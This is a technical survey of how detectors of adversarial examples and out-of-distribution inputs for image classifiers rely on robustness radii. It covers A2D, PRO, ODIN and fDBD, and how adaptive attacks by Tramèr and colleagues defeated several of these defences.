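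The upper limit on a detector's accuracy is higher for smaller budgets. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier from 2021, Tramèr lists robust accuracies of 85% at 2/255, 79% at 4/255, 59% at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. A detector built on it could therefore accept and correctly label at most 85% of natural images for a budget of 4/255, 79% for 8/255, 59% for 20/255 and 44% for 26/255. Newer classifiers would probably do better at the small budgets too, because the top robust accuracy at 8/255 has risen since 2021.

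That rise has been slow. The network from Mądry and colleagues' original work on adversarial training has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same leaderboard. The top CIFAR-10 entry is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026. It was trained on 300 million synthetic images, which fits Tramèr's view that data are the bottleneck, although it is also larger than most competing networks.

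In addition to these rejections, adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that the loss is substantial even between classifiers of the same architecture. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%.

The detector's advantage is that it can protect against perturbations twice as large. Without it, the top CIFAR-10 classifier labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and withstands the known attacks on 73.71% of images at 8/255. If the detector used exact radii and the known attacks missed no vulnerable images, it would protect the same 73.71% against wrong labels at 16/255, but it would also answer correctly on only 73.71% of unaltered images.

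### When rejection has a cost

The midpoint argument counts the rejection of an altered image as a success. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that this is often wrong in practice. A self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to step in. For 99.30% of MNIST test images, one earlier method with a budget of 0.4 rejected at least one altered version with a change of 0.02 or less.

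The ε/2 detector has the same weakness. With ε = 8/255, it accepts a natural image with a radius of 5/255, but rejects the image after a change of 1/255 straight towards the boundary, which reduces the radius to 4/255.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues therefore let the cut-off be any fraction δ of the budget. They require a correct answer for changes of up to αε and allow rejection only for larger ones. For a classifier with two labels, they prove that the detector fails on no more natural images than the original classifier does at a budget of

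ε′ = max((α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε)

The term (α + δ)ε ensures that an image still has a radius above the cut-off δε after a change of αε. The term (1 − δ)ε comes from the inequality, because a wrongly labelled version can pass the cut-off only if its source has a radius below (1 − δ)ε. The two terms are equal when δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives the cut-off ε/2 again if α is 0.

If α is 1/2 and ε is 8/255, the best cut-off is 2/255, and the guarantee covers natural images with a radius above 6/255. Changing such an image by 4/255 leaves its radius above 2/255, so the detector still accepts it. A wrongly labelled version within 8/255 has a radius below 2/255, so the detector rejects it. With the lower cut-off, the detector also accepts natural images with a radius of 3/255, but the guarantee does not cover them, because a wrongly labelled version can have a radius of up to 5/255.

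Chen, Raghuram and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, meaning that for some simple data no detector can do better. A defender who wants correct answers despite small changes, and protection from large ones, may therefore have to make natural images more robust.

### Conditions of the proof

The midpoint argument needs the exact radius of the submitted image or a proved lower bound on it. Suppose the cut-off is 4/255 and an adversarial example has a true radius of 2/255. If an attack finds no label change smaller than 5/255, a detector that relies on that attack wrongly accepts the image. A lower bound never exceeds the true radius, so its errors can only cause needless rejections. Many practical detectors instead measure how much effort an attack needs to change the label, which loses the guarantee.

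Leino and colleagues build a detector from a Lipschitz bound that provably holds across the whole input space. The detector accepts an input only if the bound rules out a label change within ε/2, so two accepted inputs within ε of each other must have the same label, even if neither is a natural image. For 63% of MNIST test images, their method certified the correct label within an ℓ2 distance of 1.58, which corresponds to a detection budget ε of 3.16.

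Obtaining such bounds can substantially reduce accuracy. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network from 2020 with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an accuracy of only 44.73% on unaltered images.

The attacker must also stay within the budget. If a natural image has a radius of 6/255, a change of 12/255 could produce an adversarial example with a radius of 6/255, which passes a cut-off of 4/255. Changes that are small in some other sense, such as a slight rotation, can far exceed the budget in ℓ∞. Tramèr notes that the reduction does not cover adversarial patches, which alter one block of pixels, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

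Protection becomes impossible once the allowed change is large enough. If two natural images with different correct labels are within ε of each other, the inequality implies that their radii cannot both exceed ε/2. One detector that Tramèr examined was reported to work on MNIST for ℓ2 changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

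The classifier must also label the source correctly. The top CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels 6.32% of unaltered test images, and the detector accepts any of these with a large radius.

Finally, the inequality limits the radius of x′ only because a differently labelled image is known to be nearby. If a classifier of cats and dogs is given a photograph of a truck, there is usually no cat or dog photograph within 8/255 of it, so the proof puts no limit on the truck photograph's radius.

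## How do detectors of adversarial inputs use the assumption, and have they held up?

Practical detectors use faster estimates of robustness that lack the guarantee of the ε/2 rule, so the case for them depends on how well they perform against attacks, including adaptive ones.

### Attack as detection

*Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed A2D, a detector that attacks every image it receives and rejects those whose label changes unusually quickly. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues renamed the method "attack as detection" and extended it to mislabelled images and to backdoored ones, which it rejects when their label changes unusually slowly.

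A2D relies on attack steps because even estimates such as CLEVER are too slow for checking images as they arrive. On one graphics card, computing an untargeted CLEVER score took about 450 seconds for an MNIST digit and 1,150 seconds for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

The defender first chooses an attack that works in small steps and stops as soon as the label changes. The most effective in most of the tests was the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeatedly shifts pixel values by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes only one such shift, so the number of steps is the same for every image and can't separate robust images from fragile ones. Zhao and colleagues count steps instead of seconds because running time depends on the hardware.

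The defender then runs the attack on about 1,000 ordinary images and records the counts. When a new image arrives, A2D attacks it and compares its count with the recorded ones. One version of the detector uses a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the new count and the mean:

z = (count − mean) / standard deviation

A2D rejects the image if z is below a cut-off such as −1.28. If the counts follow a normal distribution, about 10% of ordinary images fall below the cut-off. Suppose the labels of ordinary images change after 60 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The cut-off is then about 34 steps. An image whose label changes after 14 steps has a z-score of −2.3, so A2D rejects it.

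The other version uses nearest neighbours. The defender also records counts for 1,000 adversarial examples, which the z-score version doesn't need. A2D finds the 100 recorded counts closest to the new image's count, and rejects the image if most of them belong to adversarial examples. Both versions can combine several attacks, for instance by rejecting an image if at least two of four z-score detectors flag it.

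The table shows how the z-score version performed with BIM in 2024. A query is one call to the network, and an attack makes roughly one per step.

| Dataset | Average queries, adversarial | Average queries, ordinary | Cut-off | Adversarial examples caught | Ordinary images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 148 | 122 | 99.8% | At least 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14 | 65 | 35 | 93.0% | At least 74.0% |
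| ImageNet | 1 | 4 | 2 | 95.2% | 89.6% |

Attacks succeeded on ordinary ImageNet photographs after about four queries, so the photographs were hardly robust. A2D could still distinguish them from adversarial examples, which took only about one query, because it relies on the difference between the two groups rather than on how robust either one is.

### How much less robust are adversarial examples?

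Zhao and colleagues also tested the robustness assumption more directly. In 2024, they took the first 100 MNIST test digits that one network classified correctly, altered them with four attacks, and computed CLEVER scores for the originals and the altered versions. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes one pixel at a time, and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Zhao and colleagues had run a similar test in 2021 on 100 MNIST digits and 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the average untargeted scores, which estimate the distance to the nearest point with a different label.

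| Test | Ordinary | FGSM | BIM | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2024 | 0.0069 | 0.0031 | 0.0022 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| MNIST, 2021 | 3.5572 | 0.1093 | 0.0256 | 0.0550 | 0.0004 |
| CIFAR-10, 2021 | 0.3851 | 0.2743 | 0.0329 | 0.0128 | 0.0005 |

Ordinary images had the highest average score in all three tests. The scores for ordinary MNIST digits differ about 500-fold between the two papers, so scores can be compared only within a row.

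The 2024 result is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁹³). But it supports only the weakest version of the robustness assumption, the one about averages, and it comes from 100 handwritten digits and one network. On CIFAR-10, the 90% confidence intervals for ordinary photographs (0.385 ± 0.185) and FGSM examples (0.274 ± 0.163) overlap so much that the test doesn't establish a difference for that attack.

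The scores also seem to depend heavily on where each attack stops. C&W searches for the smallest successful change, so it stops almost on the boundary, and its examples have by far the lowest scores. FGSM takes one large step that may land well past the boundary, and its examples have the highest scores of the four attacks in all three tests.

Adversarial examples are fragile mostly in the direction of one label. When the 2024 test measured the distance to the network's least likely label, ordinary digits scored 0.0206 and adversarial examples scored between 0.0110 and 0.0130, a ratio of less than two. In the untargeted test, the ratio for C&W was about 70. According to the 2021 paper, the nearest other label is often the correct label of the original image. This is expected of images that have barely crossed a boundary.

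A2D separated adversarial examples from ordinary images better on some networks than on others. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, the version with BIM had an AUROC of 0.71 on a network with 80.3% test accuracy and 0.90 on one with 90.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ordinary images are too easy to attack on the less accurate network, so their step counts resemble those of adversarial examples. On the more accurate network, the z-score version with four attacks combined caught 70.8% of FGSM examples and 98.5% of DeepFool examples, and wrongly rejected 9.8% of ordinary images.

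None of these attacks was designed to evade A2D. The results therefore show that common attacks tend to produce fragile images, but an attacker might still be able to produce robust ones.

### A detector with the opposite rule

Yu and colleagues' detector adds Gaussian noise to the image and measures how much the network's output probabilities change. It also counts the gradient steps needed to change the label. It rejects an image if the noise has a large effect or if the step count is too high. The step-count criterion is the reverse of A2D's.

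A third detector, by Roth and co-workers (2019), uses only noise. It measures how much noise changes the predicted label's score lead over each other label, and rejects the image if any lead shrinks too much. Because it tests the robustness of the scores, it can reject an image whose label never changes.

| Detector | Expected of an ordinary image | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| A2D | The label survives many attack steps | The label changes too soon |
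| Roth and co-workers | The scores change little under noise | A lead shrinks too much under noise |
| Yu and colleagues | The output changes little under noise, but an attack soon succeeds | Noise changes the output, or the attack takes too long |

Yu and colleagues tested their detector against attackers who knew how it worked. They reported that on ImageNet it caught at least 49% of attacks, compared with 0% for earlier detectors, when it was set to wrongly reject 20% of ordinary images. This is a modest result, since rejecting 20% of all images at random would also catch 20% of attacks. They argued, though, that attackers faced a fundamental trade-off, because making an image more resistant to noise would also move it farther from the decision boundary.

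A2D's rule and its reverse can both look correct because attacks can leave images at very different distances from the boundary. C&W has a confidence setting, κ, which sets the target for how far the wrong label's score should lead the others. When κ is 0, the wrong label only has to score highest. Raising κ usually moves the image farther into the wrong region. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect on 100 images from each of two datasets.

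| | κ = 0 | κ = 2 | κ = 4 | κ = 6 | κ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: BIM steps to change the label again | 1.01 | 10.36 | 20.28 | 31.29 | 42.59 |
| MNIST: ℓ2 change from the original | 1.71 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 2.32 | 2.53 |
| CIFAR-10: BIM steps to change the label again | 1.37 | 8.53 | 17.29 | 24.47 | 34.4 |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ2 change from the original | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

On MNIST, making the change about 50% larger increased the number of steps 42-fold. Adversarial examples made with κ = 0 are extremely fragile, as A2D requires, but high-confidence ones may be harder to attack than natural images, as Yu and colleagues expect.

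*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the same pattern across standard attacks. Attacks that minimise the change to an image, such as C&W, tend to leave it unusually close to the decision boundary. Attacks that maximise the loss within a limit on that change, such as projected gradient descent, tend to make the network unusually confident in the wrong label. A detector can recognise either extreme, but an attack can succeed without producing one.

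### Adversarial examples that pass for ordinary images

Region-based classification, an early defence of this kind that Cao and Gong proposed in 2017, classifies an image using the labels of random points around it instead of the image's label alone. He et al. broke it in 2018 with high-confidence adversarial examples, which were far enough inside the wrong region that the surrounding points had the wrong label too.

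The detector of Roth and co-workers failed because an adversarial example can have ordinary scores. Roth and co-workers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues found that the standard attacks in the original evaluation had failed because they produced images that were either too sensitive to noise or classified with abnormally high confidence. They then produced misclassified images whose scores resembled those of ordinary images from another class. The detector caught 17% of these when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten. When the attack also took the noise into account, the network misclassified every image and the detector caught none of them, which made it more likely to reject an ordinary photograph than an adversarial one.

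Yu and colleagues' second check was meant to prevent attacks that rely on high confidence, since a high-confidence image usually takes many steps to attack. The detector therefore works only if no adversarial example is both stable under random noise and close to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues found that such examples often do exist near a natural image. Using them reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, with a detection rate of 0%.

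Yu and colleagues may still be right that natural images are stable under noise and easy to attack. But some adversarial examples also have both properties, so the supposed trade-off between the two checks was not strict enough to exclude them.

An image can pass both checks because random noise moves it much less towards the boundary than a targeted change of the same size does. Suppose an image has 3,072 values and the boundary near it is flat. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value has a total length of about 0.55, but most of it is parallel to the boundary, so it typically moves the image only about 0.01 towards or away from the boundary. An image at a distance of 0.03 therefore keeps its label in about 99.9% of noise samples, even though a targeted change of just over 0.03 is enough to change the label. This is true on both sides of the boundary, so it applies to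 both correctly and incorrectly labelled images.

For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and constant −5, the point (1, 1) has a radius of 0.4. Its mirror image across the boundary, (0.52, 0.36), has the same radius but gets the other label. Random noise affects their scores in the same way, and an attack needs the same number of steps for each, so no detector that uses only these quantities can accept one and reject the other.

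Reaching the mirror image takes a change of 0.8, twice the point's radius. If the boundary is flat, an attacker with a budget of ε can therefore imitate any natural image whose radius is at most ε/2, the same limit that applies to the ε/2 detector.

### A2D's own adaptive tests

Zhao and colleagues considered two ways to evade A2D. In one, an attacker would add the step count to the attack's objective and search for a wrongly labelled image that also has a high count. They judged this infeasible and did not test it, because the count has no gradient to follow and recomputing it throughout the search would take too much computation.

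A2D's lack of a usable gradient makes it harder to attack, but is weak evidence that no attack would work. The step count used by Yu and colleagues has no usable gradient either, and Tramèr and colleagues still found adversarial examples with step counts that the detector accepts. They also note that attacks that only query a model can sometimes optimise objectives that are hard to differentiate.

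The other approach was to increase κ, since high-confidence examples withstand more attack steps. Zhao and colleagues tested κ from 0 to 20 against a z-score detector that used only BIM. They call this detector a relatively weak form of A2D, so one that combines several attacks might do better.

On MNIST, the defense combined A2D with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary images. A large difference between an image and its reproduction suggests that the image is abnormal. The attack's reported success rate fell from 100% against the undefended network to 0% against the combined defense.

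In this test, A2D alone caught every adversarial example for κ up to 15 and missed about 3% at κ = 20. The autoencoder alone missed about 21% at κ = 0 and none at κ = 20. Adding the autoencoder to A2D therefore reduced the attack's success by at most about three percentage points at any setting.

However, the test ended just as A2D began to miss examples. The attacker was allowed an ℓ2 change of 8.4, but the average change at κ = 0 was only 1.71, and in one published example the change at κ = 20 was about twice that at κ = 0. If the trends in the table above continued, an example with κ = 30 would last about 157 steps, slightly more than the 148 queries for ordinary digits in the efficiency test, and would need a change of about 4.8, well within the limit. This projection is rough because the two experiments used different networks, but it suggests that A2D alone might fail at higher values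 of κ.

The autoencoder might catch those examples, because it was best at detecting large changes. But it came from MagNet, a defence that Carlini and Wagner reported breaking in 2017. Increasing κ helps an attacker evade A2D but not the autoencoder. A stronger test would use an attack aimed at both.

On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues combined A2D with an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, and allowed ℓ2 changes of up to 1.6. Without A2D, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at κ = 0, 21% at κ = 10, and never at κ = 15 or above. With A2D, its success rate was 0% at κ = 0 and at most 3% at any setting.

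The reported fall from 72% to 0% is thus for κ = 0, where the attack does not try to evade A2D. It is fairer to compare the attack's best results, which are 72% without the detector and 3% with it. This is still a large improvement, and the most encouraging result for the robustness assumption among these adaptive tests.

Adversarial training probably contributes by limiting how robust an adversarial example can be, as the inequality ρ(x) + ρ(x′) ≤ ε implies. On this network, high-confidence examples soon required changes larger than the budget.

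The test doesn't show how A2D would perform on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The earlier results give some reason for doubt, because after a change of only 0.99, adversarial examples at κ = 8 lasted 34.4 steps on average, close to the efficiency test's cut-off of 35. But those figures come from different networks, so they can't replace a direct test.

The 3% figure may also understate the attacker's chances. It is the highest success rate at any single value of κ, but an attacker could try several values on the same image and submit whichever version passed. If different images succeed at different values, the share of vulnerable images would be higher than 3%.

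### What counts as a convincing test

Researchers now expect defences to be tested against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any papers proposing defences included such tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But a defence's designers usually ran these tests themselves, and a failed attack can mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack was poor.

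Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences. They chose the defences for their variety, before knowing which ones would fail. Almost all had already undergone some form of adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks used well-known techniques and substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13. The designers of 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not respond.

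The original evaluation of Yu and colleagues' detector used a flawed adaptive attack, which optimized four objectives at once with little control over their relative importance. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one objective dominated the others, so that the attack was barely optimized to evade the detector. The attack also omitted a standard adjustment that keeps each change to the input a useful size when the network is very confident. At one budget, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one common loss function and over 32% with another, a much larger gap than usual. The same omission made the detector's own step count depend partly on confidence instead of distance.

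Adversarially trained detectors need the same scrutiny. One of the 13 defences, by Yin and co-workers (2020), used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class. Tramèr and colleagues thought its evaluation was well designed and initially expected the defence to withstand their attacks. With the cut-off set to reject 5% of ordinary images, however, they reduced the robust accuracy of one version from the reported 30% to 11% and of another from 55% to 37%. Even the better version did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

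Other combinations made adversarial training much less effective. One defence changed how the network's units respond, and its designers claimed 50% robust accuracy after adversarial training, but the re-evaluation found 0.16%. A2D can reject too many images or miss an attack, but it can't make the network itself easier to fool because it leaves the network unchanged.

These failures don't prove that A2D would fail under the same scrutiny, and Tramèr and colleagues say that a broken defence may contain a useful idea. But A2D's designers ran both of its adaptive tests themselves, using one kind of attack with one adjustable setting. The re-evaluations were more demanding because they adapted the attack to each defence and revised it after seeing why earlier attempts failed.

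Detectors of this kind may hold up best against attacks when used with adversarially trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues note that it is hard to give an altered image the same scores as an image from another class on such a network, so their attack on the detector of Roth and co-workers would probably fail. In 2020, they left open how well that detector would perform with a robust network and whether a better adaptive attack could defeat the combination.

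## Are inputs from unfamiliar classes less robust than familiar ones?

The proof that limits how robust an adversarial example can be does not apply to unfamiliar classes, so only experiments can show whether a photograph of a truck is fragile for a classifier of cats and dogs. The classifier must still label the truck "cat" or "dog", and it sometimes does so with high confidence. Detectors of unfamiliar classes are designed to catch these answers. Several use a form of robustness, but few measure the robustness radius itself.

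### How PRO lowers a score

Perturbation-Rectified Out-of-distribution detection (PRO), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, modifies an existing detection score g that tends to be higher for familiar inputs. The simplest such score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the model's confidence in its top label. PRO relies on the weakest version of the robustness assumption, applied to the score shift Δ(x):

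average Δ(x) over out-of-distribution inputs > average Δ(x) over in-distribution inputs

To make use of this difference, Chen and colleagues replace the score of each input with the lowest score nearby, which they call the adversarial score:

g*(x) = the smallest g(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Suppose a cat image and a truck image both get 97% confidence, so MSP cannot separate them. If the worst small change to each image lowers the confidence to 95% for the cat and 80% for the truck, a 90% cut-off on these new scores accepts the cat and rejects the truck.

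Finding the true minimum is too hard for a deep network, so PRO searches for a low score in a few steps:

1. Compute the image's score and record it.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel value lowers the score.
3. Move every pixel value by ε in that direction and record the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the altered image until there have been K moves, then return the lowest score on record.

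The last recorded score may not be the lowest, because the gradient describes the slope only at the current point. Chen and colleagues found that a large step in the direction of the downward slope raised the scores of many unfamiliar images.

The search also departs from the definition of g*. It never moves the image back to within ε of the original, so a pixel value can change by up to Kε after K steps. One setting for CIFAR-10 uses ε = 0.001 and K = 5, which allows a change of 0.005 in normalised pixel values. Normalisation usually stretches the original values about fourfold, so the largest possible change is about a third of one brightness level, some 25 times smaller than the usual adversarial training limit of 8/255. PRO therefore measures how sensitive a score is very close to the image, which may be a poor guide to the distance to the decision boundary.

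Chen and colleagues expected adversarial training to help PRO. They prove that if the average worst-case loss on familiar inputs is below E, then the model's lowest confidence on each input within the budget, averaged over those inputs, is above e^(−E). For example, a loss of 0.5 guarantees an average of at least about 61%. They have no such proof for unfamiliar inputs. They observe only that training does not encourage robustness on those inputs, which could still be robust.

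### PRO's results on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues tested PRO on the OpenOOD benchmark. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two collections of everyday objects. The far-OOD sets are MNIST digits, house numbers (SVHN), textures and photographs of places.

The table gives averages over the near and far sets for an ordinary network and for one that Chen and colleagues call adversarially trained, labelled LRR. Each cell shows FPR@95 (lower is better), followed by AUROC. The GEN score also depends on how the model spreads probability over the other labels. KNN compares the network's internal features for an image with those of the training images.

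| Detector | Ordinary, near | Ordinary, far | LRR, near | LRR, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2%, 0.880 | 31.7%, 0.907 | 39.8%, 0.903 | 29.4%, 0.923 |
| MSP with PRO | 35.2%, 0.891 | 29.5%, 0.905 | 27.8%, 0.906 | 25.7%, 0.921 |
| GEN | 53.7%, 0.882 | 34.7%, 0.914 | 53.1%, 0.901 | 37.7%, 0.932 |
| GEN with PRO | 33.9%, 0.907 | 27.5%, 0.923 | 25.8%, 0.932 | 16.9%, 0.959 |
| KNN | 34.0%, 0.906 | 24.3%, 0.930 | 40.4%, 0.912 | 24.9%, 0.943 |
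| ODIN | 76.2%, 0.829 | 57.6%, 0.880 | 75.5%, 0.771 | 65.4%, 0.796 |

On the ordinary network, PRO reduced near-OOD error by 13 percentage points for MSP and 20 for GEN. The best PRO variant roughly matched KNN on the near-OOD sets but did worse on the far-OOD sets. On LRR, GEN with PRO was by far the best detector in the table.

Adding PRO to MSP changed AUROC by no more than about 0.01 in all four columns, so most of the improvement was at the one cut-off that FPR@95 uses. PRO was also not clearly more useful on a robust network. It lowered MSP's near-OOD error by 12 points on LRR and by 13 on the ordinary network, though it helped GEN more on LRR.

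LRR is also poor evidence about training against norm-bounded perturbations. Chen and colleagues chose their robust networks mainly from RobustBench's ranking for common corruptions, such as blur and noise. They say LRR was trained by "learning rate rewinding", which they cite from work on compressing networks, and give no perturbation budget for it. Another of their robust networks uses AugMix, a data augmentation method. These networks may well resist small perturbations better than ordinary ones, but the results should not be credited to adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues define it.

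LRR was also the most favourable of the four robust CIFAR-10 networks. PRO raised the average FPR@95 of MSP on two others, both ensembles, from 21.4% to 23.1% and from 25.2% to 29.1%. On the AugMix network, the rate stayed at about 25%.

On ordinary networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have 100 and 1,000 classes, PRO changed the FPR@95 of MSP and GEN by less than two points, sometimes for the worse. Chen and colleagues traced this to the familiar images. A perturbation of 0.001 barely changed the network's confidence on these images for CIFAR-10, but changed it more for datasets with more classes. So familiar images seem to become less robust as classification gets harder, which narrows the gap between them and unfamiliar images.

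Chen and colleagues measured the gap directly as well as inferring it from better detection. They plotted how much one gradient step changed the network's confidence on each image. On CIFAR-10, confidence shifted more for unfamiliar images, even on a network without adversarial training. On ImageNet, many familiar images' scores stayed almost unchanged, but a notable share fell substantially. These plots only approximate Δ because one gradient step can miss the largest change within the budget. They also show changes in confidence rather than in predicted labels.

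### Why ODIN can raise the score instead

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant proposed in 2017, alters each image slightly to raise the model's confidence, and relies on confidence rising more for familiar images. This seems to contradict PRO, which lowers confidence and relies on it falling more for unfamiliar images. A small enough change should raise a smooth score by about as much as the opposite change lowers it.

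The two can be compatible because they usually use different scores. Before computing confidence, ODIN divides the network's raw scores by a temperature, typically 1,000. This makes the resulting confidence change almost in proportion to the raw scores. Without the temperature, a confidence near 100% barely changes when the raw scores change.

Suppose a model has two labels, and the raw score of the predicted label leads by 8 for a familiar image and by 1 for an unfamiliar one. A small change to the image can shift the familiar image's lead by 2 and the unfamiliar image's by 1. With a temperature of 1,000, the familiar image's confidence therefore moves about twice as far, which is the difference ODIN relies on. Without the temperature, lowering the leads to 6 and 0 reduces the familiar image's confidence from 99.97% to 99.75% and the unfamiliar image's from 73% to 50%, which is the difference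 PRO relies on. The familiar image probably also has the larger radius, since it would take four such changes to remove its lead, compared with one for the unfamiliar image.

Temperature does not explain all the results. One PRO variant also used a temperature of 1,000 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and its average FPR@95 was 31.9%, compared with 63.8% for ODIN. Chen and colleagues suggest that ODIN raises the network's confidence on near-OOD images but leaves its already high confidence on familiar images unchanged. On this account, confidence on unfamiliar photographs is easy to raise as well as lower, so ODIN's premise is wrong for them.

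Familiar photographs may be less robust than unfamiliar images when the unfamiliar images are as plain as MNIST digits on a black background. On all five CIFAR-10 networks, ODIN separated digits from familiar photographs with a higher AUROC than MSP did, while adding PRO to MSP increased the error rate for digits. On the AugMix network, the FPR@95 for digits was 13.7% with MSP, 19.3% with PRO and 1.0% with ODIN.

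### Distance to the boundary in feature space

*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2024) introduced fDBD, another detector that measures distance to the decision boundary, but in the network's last internal layer rather than in pixels. This layer represents an image as a list of numbers, called features, and the network computes each label's score from them with a linear formula. The boundary between any two labels is therefore flat, and the distance to it follows the same formula as for the linear classifier with weights (3, 4).

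If z is the feature list, the predicted label has weights w₁ and constant b₁, and another label has w₂ and b₂, then the distance is

|(w₁ − w₂)·z + (b₁ − b₂)| / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

This is exact for the nearest boundary. For other labels it is a lower bound, since the network may assign a third label on the far side of the boundary. Liu and Qin report a relative error below 1.5%. Computing the distances adds almost no time to the 0.53 milliseconds the network takes per image, whereas estimating them by repeated optimisation takes about a second.

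fDBD averages the distance over all the other labels. Liu and Qin found that familiar images tended to have larger average distances, for example when they compared CIFAR-10 photographs with house numbers. But the groups overlapped, partly because the distance grew for both familiar and unfamiliar images as their features moved away from the mean of the training features. An unfamiliar image far from the mean could be as far from the boundaries as a familiar image close to it.

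Liu and Qin therefore divide the average distance to the boundaries by the distance from the training mean. With invented numbers, a familiar image with an average boundary distance of 6 that lies 10 from the mean would score 0.6. An unfamiliar image with an average boundary distance of 8 that lies 20 from the mean would score 0.4. fDBD would reject the unfamiliar image even though it is farther from the boundaries.

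fDBD divides a input's distance to the decision boundaries by its distance from the mean of the training features. It therefore needs unfamiliar inputs to be less robust only than familiar inputs equally far from the mean, not less robust in general. If all the boundaries pass through the mean, moving features directly away from it increases both distances by the same factor, so the score stays the same. The score then depends only on direction, and a detector that uses it no longer treats distance to the boundary as a sign of familiarity.

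With this correction, fDBD worked well on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Its average FPR@95 over four unfamiliar datasets was 31.1%, compared with 60.8% for MSP and 33.7% for KNN. These results are good evidence for the corrected claim about features, but extending it to pixels requires knowing how far a small change to the image can move the features. If a pixel change of size 1 could move the features by up to 50, a feature distance of 5 would guarantee a pixel distance of only at least 0.1.

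### Networks trained against bounded attacks

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) made the most direct comparison on networks adversarially trained against norm-bounded perturbations. They attacked familiar and unfamiliar images with the same method and budget. One network was trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the other on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. For each image, they picked a random label other than the network's current answer, then used projected gradient descent to try to make the network predict that label.

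The table shows the networks' average confidence on the unaltered images, followed by how often the attack succeeded. VOC12 is a collection of everyday photographs.

| Images | CIFAR-10 network | MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93%, 22.9% (familiar) | 77%, 97.6% |
| MNIST digits | 81%, 5.1% | 98%, 1.5% (familiar) |
| ImageNet photographs | 74%, 44.9% | 79%, 97.2% |
| VOC12 photographs | 75%, 54.9% | 76%, 99.3% |
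| Photographs from the internet | 74%, 46.3% | 74%, 95.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 52%, 87.9% | 92%, 100% |

The true share of images with a radius within the budget may be higher than these percentages, because a failed attack may have missed a change that would have worked, or another label may have been closer.

Attacks on the MNIST network rarely succeeded on digits and almost always succeeded on everything else. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 network succeeded about twice as often on unfamiliar photographs as on familiar ones, and almost four times as often on noise. The exception was again MNIST digits, which were harder to attack than the photographs this network was trained on. This fits their behaviour under PRO and ODIN.

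On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, attacks succeeded on nearly 100% of both familiar and unfamiliar images. With an attack budget this large, the test cannot show which group is more robust on an ordinary network. It does suggest that adversarial training increased robustness more for familiar images than for most unfamiliar ones, as one would expect because its objective averages only over the training distribution.

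The size of the gap depends on the label the attacker wants. When Sehwag and colleagues targeted the CIFAR-10 network's least likely label, their attack succeeded on 5.1% of familiar photographs, 4.9% of ImageNet photographs and 12.2% of photographs from the internet. An unfamiliar photograph may be easy to push into a few plausible classes and hard to push into the rest. The radius depends only on the easy directions, but a detector that tests other directions would find no gap.

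### Unfamiliar or merely uncertain?

Low robustness might be a sign that the model's prediction is uncertain, whatever the source of the uncertainty. An image from an unfamiliar class would then be fragile for the same reason as a confusing photograph of a cat. The evidence for this explanation comes from images from familiar classes that a network misclassifies.

In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) used the robustness radius to detect such mistakes. They estimated it with FGSM, which is a one-step attack, and a binary search for the smallest step that changed the label. The table gives the median ℓ∞ radius for one type of network after ordinary and adversarial training, and how well the radius separated correct from wrong answers.

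| Training | Correct answers | Wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00089 | 0.00017 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.001 | 0.00334 | 0.00049 | 0.825 |

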